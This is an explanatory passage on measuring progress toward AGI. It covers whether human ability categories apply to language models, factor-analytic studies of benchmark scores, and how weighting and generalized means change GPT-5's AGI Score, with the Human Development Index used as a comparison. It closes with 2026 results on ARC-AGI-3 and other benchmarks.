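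Psychologists also disagree about how human abilities divide. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but refer readers to Wasserman (2019) and Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) for its strengths and limitations. A common criticism is that tests of the theory's broad abilities mostly measure something else. The general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's test scores. Another 20 to 25% may be measurement error, such as from tiredness or lucky guesses. If *g* accounts for 45% of the variation in a test of visual processing and error for 20%, at most 35% is left for visual processing and anything peculiar to that test, so the score would reflect *g* more than visual processing.

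Whether two abilities are really separate matters a great deal to a psychologist diagnosing a particular weakness in a patient, but it matters less for a checklist. If visual processing and reasoning turn out to be a single ability in people, a tester who checks both has still covered everything, though that ability then counts twice in a total score.

The claim that a machine needs every human ability is the most doubtful of the three. People need to focus their attention because they can take in only a little at a time, and a machine with fewer limits might need to do so less. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind allow for this by testing only what a system can accomplish, so a machine can pass an attention task without anything like human attention.

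Human categories also have a practical justification, because people designed most jobs, tools and institutions for other people. A worker who can't remember yesterday's meeting will be at a disadvantage, even if some other kind of mind could manage well without memory. This supports using the list as a guide to usefulness in a human world, but it doesn't show that every possible general intelligence must have human abilities.

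### What happens when a machine takes a human test

The argument also assumes that testers can measure a human ability in a machine. Digit span, one of the simplest tests of human memory, illustrates three ways this can go wrong. The tester reads out a list of random digits and the person repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the person makes mistakes. This tests short-term memory because the person can't hear the digits again.

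Digit span, the length of the longest list of digits someone can repeat from memory, has good construct validity for people because it measures the memory it is meant to measure. If a tester types the digits into a language model, the list stays in the model's input while the model writes its answer. The test then mostly measures the model's ability to copy text, and a list of seventy digits may be no harder than a list of seven.

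The AGI Score has a similar problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, which includes recalling short lists and changing them as instructed, but GPT-5 handles long documents much better. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that part of this improvement appears under reading comprehension, so a reader who looked only at the working-memory score would see no change.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure a model's memory. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the size of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, could be a rough substitute for digit span. Da Pelo and colleagues credit the model Centaur with keeping information available but not with having a humanlike memory capacity, because people can hold only three or four items in mind and Centaur has no comparable limit. A larger context window would therefore improve a model's memory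 by Ilić and Gignac's measure without making it more humanlike by Da Pelo and colleagues' standard.

Even a test that measures memory in both people and machines may not measure it on the same scale. Measurement invariance is the condition that it does. It can be expressed by adding a baseline to the formula for a test with one underlying factor:

score = baseline + loading × ability + remainder

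For a score to mean the same thing in people and machines, the baseline and the loading must be the same in both. The loading is positive in people, since those with better memories repeat longer lists, but close to zero in a model that copies the list. The baseline can differ as well. If the tester reads the digits aloud to a model that has a perfect memory but mishears one digit in ten, the model will repeat a list of seven correctly only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Converting that result into a human percentile will make the model appear to have a poor memory, although its errors come from mishearing.

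Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. If a tester takes digit lists from a published manual, the model might have been trained on them. New random digits are easy to generate, but new vocabulary tests and picture puzzles are much harder to produce because writing them takes skill. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing only the names in arithmetic problems, drastically changed models' scores. This suggests that some scores depend on familiar wording as well as ability.

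Using new digits prevents contamination but doesn't stop the model from copying them. A task that makes copying useless, such as tracking a number through a long series of changes, may have better construct validity. The tester would then need new human scores and evidence that the task works the same way for humans and models.

### Whether machine abilities group as human ones do

Digit span is a single test, but researchers can also treat each language model as if it were a person and look for patterns in scores across many tests. If the patterns matched those in people, the case for using human categories would be stronger.

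Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this with 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Ryan Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's faculties. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models. The table compares the results with typical figures for people.

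| Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Many kinds | 0.45 to 0.50 | A general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variation |
| 29 models | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors together explain 82% |
| 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor explains 66%; a smaller one covers knowledge and reading |
| 156 models | 10 | Not reported | A single factor explains 75% |

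The correlations between tests are positive in models, as in people, and seem to be stronger. Krakauer's average of 0.82 for a smaller set of tests fits this pattern. Ilić and Gignac think the correlations are stronger partly because benchmarks are very reliable. Many have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired. When they used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. They also had no tests of spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests tends to produce higher correlations.

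Studies agree less about how the abilities divide. The study of 29 models found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). However, its statistical model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.90. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, attributes the differences between such studies to their choice of models and benchmarks.

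Ilić and Gignac made the most direct test of CHC theory. They assigned three tests each to fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, and checked whether the models' scores followed these four categories under a general factor. The analysis failed, producing negative values for quantities that can't be below zero. They then used a standard procedure for choosing the number of factors, which indicated one, but a single factor fitted the scores poorly and a two-factor solution was unstable. They settled on a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of tests.

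HellaSwag, one of the tests assigned to fluid reasoning, shows why the four categories didn't hold. The test-taker has to pick which of four sentences most plausibly continues a short description.

| Test | Category Ilić and Gignac gave it | Correlation with HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics problems | Fluid reasoning | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | Fluid reasoning | 0.58 |
| US history passages | Reading and writing | 0.82 |
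| Health questions | Specialist knowledge | 0.83 |
| Winogrande | Reading and writing | 0.95 |

Psychologists say that tests have convergent validity when those for the same ability correlate with each other, and discriminant validity when those for different abilities correlate less. If the categories were right, HellaSwag should correlate most strongly with the other reasoning tests, but it correlates more strongly with tests for other abilities.

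This could mean that human categories don't apply to language models, or that HellaSwag isn't a test of fluid reasoning. In their study of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues labelled it a test of domain knowledge, and its scores correlated with comprehension scores. When specialists disagree about which category a test belongs in, its results can't show whether the categories are real.

Some evidence suggests that human-like groups exist beneath the general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analyzes a newer leaderboard and again finds one general factor. After accounting for that factor, the researchers found that scores on two knowledge tests were still correlated, as were scores on two tests that require several steps of reasoning. But this is weak evidence, because the pattern changed when they rescaled the scores.

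### What the general factor might be

Both Krakauer's correlations and the general factor in these larger studies could have arisen without a shared underlying ability. Kearns argues that model size is an important cause. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a factor that seems to represent ability may largely reflect the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

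Figures from Ilić and Gignac allow a rough check of whether model size explains the correlations between tests. Their general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with size, measured by number of parameters, and an average loading of 0.81 on the tests. If size affected the tests only through the general factor, a typical test would correlate with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or about 0.44. Two tests with nothing in common except size would then correlate with each other at 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19. Using a rank correlation of 0.62, which allows for the fact that extra size helps less and less, raises this to about 0.25. The actual average correlation between tests was 0.73.

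The number of parameters therefore explains only a small part of the pattern. Other things that improve models generally, such as more and better training data, could explain much of the rest. Kearns also doubts that language models form a population the way people do. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the models change so quickly that a pattern found one year may be gone the next.

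Training can also separate abilities in ways that have no obvious human parallel. Among the 29 models, those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). This is only an association, but it suggests that developers can change how a model's abilities relate to each other by changing its training. A grouping that holds for today's models might therefore not hold for models trained differently.

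Machine abilities are therefore correlated with one another, as human abilities are, but there is little evidence that they divide into the categories of CHC theory. The studies also can't test most of the AGI Score's ten domains, because they rely on benchmarks of language, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Adding a memory test might not help, because if every model scored zero for storing new memories, the scores wouldn't vary and no memory factor could appear. Factor analysis of human scores misses abilities that everyone has for the same reason. The abilities that every current machine lacks are among the most important to include in a definition of AGI, but factor analysis of machine scores can't identify them.

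### Categories made for machines

Some researchers look for categories in machine results instead of borrowing them from people. Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that uses a language model's size to help predict a small number of underlying capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict benchmark scores, allowing for errors in the benchmarks. Because size enters the calculation separately, it is less likely to be mistaken for an ability.

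Kearns applied this to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The model described the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity, and no longer produced a dominant factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on tests that Kearns had held back better than an earlier method based on scaling laws, which are equations that relate a language model's size to its performance.

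Capabilities derived from existing benchmarks are useful for predicting how a model will do on a new test, but they are a poor basis for a definition of AGI. They leave out any ability that no benchmark tests. They also include no human standard, so a developer could learn that one model has more of a capability than another without learning whether either has as much as a person.

Another approach uses a common set of scales for many tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* mentions a 2025 proposal for a hierarchy of general scales based on theory. Such scales can describe the difficulty of the questions instead of the people or machines that answer them. For example, experts could rate each question from 0 to 5 for the reasoning it requires, and separately for the knowledge. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its reasoning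 is at about level 3, provided the questions don't also differ in the knowledge they require.

People can answer the same questions, so the scales allow a comparison with humans without assuming that human and machine abilities form the same groups. They can also show why a system fails. A model that gets only the knowledge-heavy questions wrong probably needs more knowledge. But someone still has to decide which demands to rate, and a rating based on what people find hard may not match what is hard for a machine. Repeating seventy digits would be at the top of a memory scale for people, but a language model can do it by copying.

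## How weights and ways of combining scores change the result

Two people who agree on the list of categories and every test result can still get different totals if they weight or combine the scores differently. Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's score in each of their ten domains, so anyone can try other ways of combining them. Their own method, a plain average, gives 57%.

### What a weight does

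An average multiplies each category score by its weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each *s* is a score, each *w* is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A one-point rise in the first category adds w₁ to the total, so a rise of w₂ ÷ w₁ points in that category makes up for a one-point loss in the second. If memory has a weight of 20% and speed 5%, four extra points for speed make up for one lost point for memory.

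In a weighted average, the weights determine how many points gained in one category make up for a point lost in another, though people tend to read a weight as the category's importance. This tradeoff is the same at every score level. A point lost in memory lowers the average by the same amount whether the system is losing the last of its memory or slipping slightly from a perfect score.

Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a category's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If every system scores between 90 and 100 for knowledge, and knowledge has a 10% weight, it can separate their total scores by at most one point. The AGI Score rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Reasoning, knowledge, speed and the two long-term memory domains all had the same weight, but reasoning contributed seven points, knowledge one, and the other three none.

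Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to prioritise breadth. This is a good reason to give each domain a substantial share of the score, but it doesn't settle how to divide that share within a domain. Planning is worth 1% of the AGI Score, the same as moving a mouse pointer, and the quality of a system's synthetic voice is worth 3%. A system that lost all ability to plan would therefore score the same as before if it learned to use a pointer, and two points higher if it acquired a natural, responsive voice instead.

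### GPT-5's score under other weights

The result of equal weighting also depends on how the domains are divided. The AGI Score counts storing memories and retrieving them as two domains, in which GPT-5 scored 0 and 40. Merging them into one domain with a score of 20 would leave nine domains and an average of 550 ÷ 9, or about 61. One could equally argue that knowledge, literacy and mathematics belong together because they are all products of schooling. Merging those three instead lowers the average to 47.

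In his 2025 paper on AGI evaluation, Reynolds had already objected to equal weights. He argued that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that stores nothing can't build on experience. He proposed weighting each ability by how strongly it reflects the general factor, *g*, in people and by how much other abilities depend on it.

weight = λ × (share based on *g*) + (1 − λ) × (share based on dependence)

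λ sets the balance between the two. Reynolds would vary it from 0.6 to 0.9 and publish the resulting range of totals. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for literacy and working memory, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% for each long-term memory domain, and 6% for speed.

With those weights GPT-5's total rises to 64 because storage now counts for less, which is awkward for an argument that began with missing memory. The abilities most closely tied to *g* in people include several that language models are good at. Those ties describe how people differ from one another, which is poor evidence of what a machine would lose by having no memory at all. Reynolds recognises the problem and offers the human figures as a stopgap. He would prefer weights from experiments that impair one ability in an AI system and measure the damage to the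 others.

The table shows both models' totals, recalculated from their published domain scores. In the last two rows, each weight can vary between 5% and 15%. A model's total is highest when its five best domains get 15% each and the other five get 5% each, and lowest when those weights are swapped.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27 | 57 |
| Long-term memory as one domain | 27.8 | 61.1 |
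| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics as one domain | 18.8 | 47.1 |
| Illustrative weights from Reynolds | 29.8 | 63.9 |
| Lowest total with weights of 5% to 15% | 15.5 | 43.5 |
| Highest total with weights of 5% to 15% | 38.5 | 70.5 |

A claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI is therefore much less exact than it sounds. The extreme rows use weights chosen to produce a particular result, but the rows above them don't, and the scores in those rows still range from 47 to 64.

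GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

### Making weak scores count for more

All these totals are still averages, so strong domains can make up for weak ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is the real mistake. He holds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area because abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning relies on working memory, and learning relies on long-term memory.

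His alternative uses the generalized mean, a family of averages controlled by a number *p*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, takes its place. At *p* = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as *p* tends to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

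For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and the harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) = 18. A system with two scores of 50 has a mean of 50 by all three methods.

Fourati doesn't want to pick one value of *p*. A *p* of 1 hides serious weaknesses, and a very low *p* makes the total insensitive to everything except the worst category. He therefore calculates Mₚ for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results. By this averaged measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He worked from the first version of the AGI Score, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.)

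#### The trouble with zero

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. To keep the mean above zero, Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which implies that he used this value on a scale from 0 to 1, where it equals 0.0001%. On the 0-to-100 scale printed with his formula, the same value would have given a mean of about 10%.

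The test results don't determine this constant, but it has a large effect. The table shows results for GPT-5 recalculated from the current domain scores, where the only change is how memory storage counts toward the total.

| Memory storage counted as | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Averaged measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001%, the constant from Fourati | 57 | 15 | 23 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 | 36 |
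| 10%, as if GPT-5 had passed one task | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| 30% | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Part of a single long-term memory domain | 61 | 54 | 54 |

Assuming that the smallest detectable memory score is 1%, rather than 0.0001%, would more than double the geometric mean without retesting the model. A system can earn one more point for memory storage by reproducing a phone number or a limerick from an earlier session, and that point would raise the geometric mean from 15 to 49. Full marks for speed would add seven points but raise the geometric mean only from 15 to 17.

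Fourati presents the 30% case as a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 and takes the large rise in its score as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly improve overall coherence. But most of that rise comes from no longer having a zero. Going from the constant to 1% adds 24 points to the geometric mean, and going from 1% to 30% adds about 15 more.

The last row shows a more serious problem with Fourati's measure. Combining the two memory domains changes the arithmetic mean by four points but more than doubles Fourati's score. The stricter rule was meant to expose weaknesses that an average hides, but it does so only when the list puts them in their own categories. It also makes the total depend more on how the list divides up the abilities.

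The difficulty is greater within the domains, where Fourati also uses geometric means to combine the narrower abilities. This lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all five abilities count equally, and he concludes that even 24% is optimistic. Many of these abilities, however, are worth a single point that a system either earns or doesn't, so zeros are common. A geometric mean may suit scores that vary by degree, but it is a bad way to combine passes and fails. By the same method, a person who passed nine of the ten speed tests would score 25% for speed.

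#### Does it agree with other tests?

For outside support, Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to require reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of the puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult collection of reasoning tests, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its 7%.

These matches are weak evidence because the percentages measure different things. A score on ARC-AGI-2 is the share of puzzles solved, so it depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Scores on an easier set might have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

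Later results also make it unlikely that ARC-AGI-2 and Fourati's measure will keep agreeing. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved 31.1% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which don't require a model to remember anything between sessions. Under Fourati's measure, a model with no memory storage can't score above about 38%, even with full marks in the other nine domains. If such a model solved more than about 38% of the puzzles, its two scores would diverge.

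#### The test on 17 benchmarks

Fourati also applied the method to 17 published benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67% on the averaged measure. No model scored zero on any of these tests, so the constant has no effect and the results represent the method more fairly. The table shows two of the means, recalculated from the scores in his paper.

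| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first under either rule, but GPT-5.1 falls behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the geometric mean because of one benchmark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would also lead by the geometric mean, 46 to 43.

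The geometric mean gives the more useful ranking here for someone choosing a model to operate a computer, but the low score is irrelevant to someone who wants help with mathematics. Fourati himself warns that any such total reflects only the tests that go into it. These 17 tests include nothing on continual learning or long-term memory, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 67% doesn't measure either ability.

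### The Human Development Index

Economists have also argued about how to combine scores for countries. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. In 2010 UNDP switched from an arithmetic mean of the three to a geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers this arguably the most significant innovation in measurement in that year's report.

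UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) gives much the same reason as Fourati: a country shouldn't be able to make up for poor health, point for point, with a high income. With a geometric mean, a 1% fall in any of the three component indices has the same effect on the total.

The trade-off between categories therefore changes with the scores. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* examines the trade-offs implied by that index's new formula. With equal weights, a small gain in one category makes up for a loss in another when both are the same percentage of their current scores. For GPT-5, which scores 30 for speed and 100 for mathematics, one point of speed would be worth about 3.3 points of mathematics. Anyone who uses the formula accepts that rate, though it isn't obvious that anyone would choose it if asked directly.

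*The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), immediately criticised the change for making Africa look worse. A geometric mean can't be higher than the arithmetic mean of the same scores, and it is furthest below when the scores are most uneven. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) defended the index, replying that critics should judge a method by its principles rather than by whether they like the results. Similarly, a low AGI score for GPT-5 is not a reason to prefer a formula, even for someone who thinks GPT-5 was overrated.

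The index differs from the AGI Score in two important ways. The first concerns what counts as zero for each component, which UNDP has to decide. For life expectancy it chose 20 years, reasoning that a society below roughly that level would die out. With that minimum, a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 50 increases the amount above the minimum from 20 years to 30, and raises the whole index by about 14%. With a minimum of zero years, the same improvement would raise the index by only about 8%.

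UNDP can defend its minimum with historical evidence, but a zero in the AGI Score means only that a system passed none of the tasks. An easier set of tasks might have produced a 10 or a 20. This difference has little effect on an arithmetic mean, since ten extra points in one domain add one point to the total. But it can determine the result of a geometric mean, which is zero if any domain score is zero.

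The other difference is in what equal weights mean. UNDP calls its equal weights a normative assumption that people value the three components equally. That reasoning suits an index of well-being, because well-being has a lot to do with what people value. But how much an intelligent system depends on its memory is at least partly a question of fact. Researchers could investigate it with experiments like those Reynolds proposes, and until they do, equal weights are a convention.

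Before combining scores, an author also has to put them on a common scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends this step to "avoid adding up apples and oranges" and describes several methods with different side effects. One of them, min-max scaling, gives the lowest performer 0 and the highest 1. Suppose three models score 88, 90 and 92 for knowledge and 0, 50 and 100 for memory. After min-max scaling, both sets of scores become 0, 0.5 and 1. A four-point gap in knowledge then counts as much as a 100-point gap in memory, even though the nominal weights haven't changed.

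The OECD also warns that authors sometimes choose indicators arbitrarily, with little attention to how they relate to one another. Overlapping categories then count the same thing twice.

### Average, minimum or no total

An ordinary average is easy to check, and it rises whenever a system improves in any category. It also has less random error than the individual scores. If each of ten domain scores has an independent error of about 5 points, the error in their average is only about 1.6 points. An average may therefore be enough for tracking whether AI systems are improving broadly from year to year. High scores can still offset low ones, but this matters less here because nobody is using the total to claim that a system has every ability.

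Calling a system an AGI, however, makes a claim about the abilities it might lack, and a good average can't support that claim. Reynolds (2026) gives the example of a law firm that wants to use AI for research. If the system cites a case that doesn't exist, its skill with numbers doesn't make up for the error, so the firm may reasonably treat invented citations as disqualifying. A definition of AGI can similarly set a minimum in every category.

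The result then depends mostly on where the minimum is set. GPT-5 would miss a minimum of 30 only in memory storage, but it would miss a minimum of 50 in five domains. Minimums are also more sensitive to random errors in testing. If a system's true score were 80 in all ten domains, with the same 5-point errors as before, its lowest measured score would be about 72 on average, so a minimum of 75 would usually reject a system that deserves to pass. Retesting the weakest domains would help, as would accounting for the size of the errors when setting the minimum.

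The two rules give more similar results near the top of the scale, because an average of 95, the threshold in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast, leaves little room for a weak domain. The choice of rule therefore matters most for uneven systems with mid-range scores, which are the systems people are most likely to argue about.

Burnell and colleagues avoid the choice by proposing a cognitive profile with no total, because a total would hide where a system is strong or weak. But a category score can also hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in a model's overall score was less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points, with gains and losses cancelling out.

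Journalists, investors and regulators want to know whether a system is AGI or how close it is, and a profile of category scores doesn't tell them. If the authors don't supply a total, someone else will probably add up the categories with less care. But category scores let readers choose weights that suit their purpose. A company that needs meetings transcribed can look mainly at speech recognition and ignore mathematics. A laboratory that wants an assistant for a two-year project can rule out any system that scores zero for storing memories, whatever its average.

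## What the definitions say about the models of 2026

Definitions that average the categories and definitions that set a minimum in each both require test results, and the leading models of 2026 have hardly any official ones. The table shows the last system officially assessed under each definition.

| Definition | Last system judged | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoxville workshop's fourteen areas | None | – | None |
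| Microsoft Research's "sparks" evaluation | GPT-4 | March 2023 | "A significant step towards AGI" |
| Five kinds of breadth | ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude | October 2023 | Most important parts of AGI achieved |
| OECD's nine scales | The best AI of any kind | November 2024 | Level 2 or 3 on every scale |
| Levels of AGI | Leading language models | 2025 | Emerging AGI |
| AGI Score | GPT-5 | October 2025 | 57% |
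| DeepMind's ten faculties | Hypothetical systems only | March 2026 | None |
| Metaculus' two lists of tests | No system has qualified | October 2026 | Both questions apparently still open |

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still listed AGI Scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody else appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. An outsider's score wouldn't be fully comparable with theirs, because Hendrycks and colleagues keep their Raven's matrices private.

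Without official results, people used other tests to argue about whether AGI had arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. No present result could refute this, because it predicts how people will see the period later. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials don't formally claim AGI.

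To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. These scores are relevant, but they don't show whether Astra meets the definition, because they measure the share of test tasks it completes rather than the share of the economy's work it does better than people.

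### The 43 points GPT-5 missed

The AGI Score gives the most detailed account of what a leading model lacked in 2025, so it is a useful guide to what a 2026 model would have to improve.

| Domain | Points missed | Where GPT-5 lost them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 10 | Every task |
| Speed | 7 | Searching, comparing, reacting, moving a pointer |
| Working Memory | 6 | Sounds, most visual tasks, half of the tasks that mix senses |
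| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 6 | Invented facts (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual Processing | 6 | Perception (2), visual reasoning (2), generation (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory Processing | 4 | Word sounds, conversation, rhythm, music |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 3 | Induction (2), card sorting (1) |
| General Knowledge | 1 | Culture |

The strongest evidence of progress in 2026 concerns reasoning, which accounts for only three of these points.

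### Working out unfamiliar rules

Hendrycks and colleagues say their induction test is related to the ARC-AGI puzzles and their card-sorting test to the third version, ARC-AGI-3. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, puts a system in an interactive, game-like environment without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers solve essentially all the environments.

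ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, connects models to them with two kinds of software, called harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

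| Model | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first two scores are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

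Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The choice of harness had been in dispute since the summer. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that nobody should use a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The Decoder reports that he accepted general settings that any customer can use, if testers publish the settings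 and the cost.

This is a sensible rule. Preserved reasoning helps with almost any long task, so it can reasonably count as part of the system. A guide to the games would help only with those games, so a high score achieved with one would show little about how the system handles unfamiliar problems. But testers still need a common harness to compare two models rather than two companies' software.

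Astra's results are good evidence that a model can now efficiently work out rules that nobody has explained to it. The claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data is no longer plausible. However, the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, so an action has the same effect every time. In an office, instructions conflict, colleagues change their minds, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right.

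ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI, as TNW reports. But on OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested and praises how efficiently it learns. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also found the model impressive and was pleased that it wrote down the rules of each game in symbols, an approach he had defended for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

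An advance that greatly raises scores on ARC-AGI-3 may add little to a model's AGI Score. Leading models went from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness within months. If Astra otherwise had GPT-5's profile, full marks for induction and card sorting would raise its AGI Score from 57% to 60%. Even that gain is uncertain, because GPT-5 seemed to lose induction points partly through poor vision.

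### Invented facts

The AGI Score's limit on invented facts, fewer than 5% false answers on SimpleQA, rewards caution as well as knowledge. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines the other 37, while another gets 93 right and 7 wrong, only the first meets the threshold, although the second knows far more. A model that declined every question would also meet it, but a grader could still withhold the points because the threshold is only a necessary condition.

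Better general knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee better results here. VentureBeat describes a newer test, AA-Omniscience, which measures both factual recall and invented answers on 6,000 questions in areas such as business, health and law. It reports that the most accurate models aren't always the most trustworthy. This supports testing recall and invented answers separately, but an AA-Omniscience result can't be converted into a SimpleQA result, because the questions differ and a model may guess more readily in some subjects than in others.

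### Vision, hearing and speed

Visual reasoning is one of the hardest parts of the AGI Score to pass, because a model needs more than 80% on each of five tests:

- SPACE, which covers a range of spatial skills;
- SpatialViz-Bench, on rotating and folding shapes in the mind;
- CharXiv, on reading charts and figures;
- ERQA, on reasoning about physical actions, such as which path a zip should follow;
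- ClockBench, on reading the hands of a clock.

A model that scored 95% on four of them and 79% on the clocks would get neither of the two points.

The 2026 evidence on perception and spatial ability is indirect. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Operating a computer requires interpreting the screen, so the score suggests useful progress in perception. But most software has written labels, and recognising a button doesn't require rotating a shape. Live Science describes demonstrations in which Astra wrote code for three-dimensional designs and laid out circuit boards. These tasks appear spatial, but the company chose the examples, and a model may rely partly on its knowledge of code when it writes design code.

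In hearing, GPT-5 already had full marks for transcribing speech, including noisy recordings. It also had two of the three points for its voice, and probably missed the third on natural conversation, which requires talking without long delays or frequent interruptions. It scored nothing for distinguishing and combining the sounds in words, keeping a rhythm or judging simple music. The results behind September's claims about AGI concerned games, software, computer use and cybersecurity, so they don't show whether a model can judge simple music, for example by telling which of two piano notes is higher.

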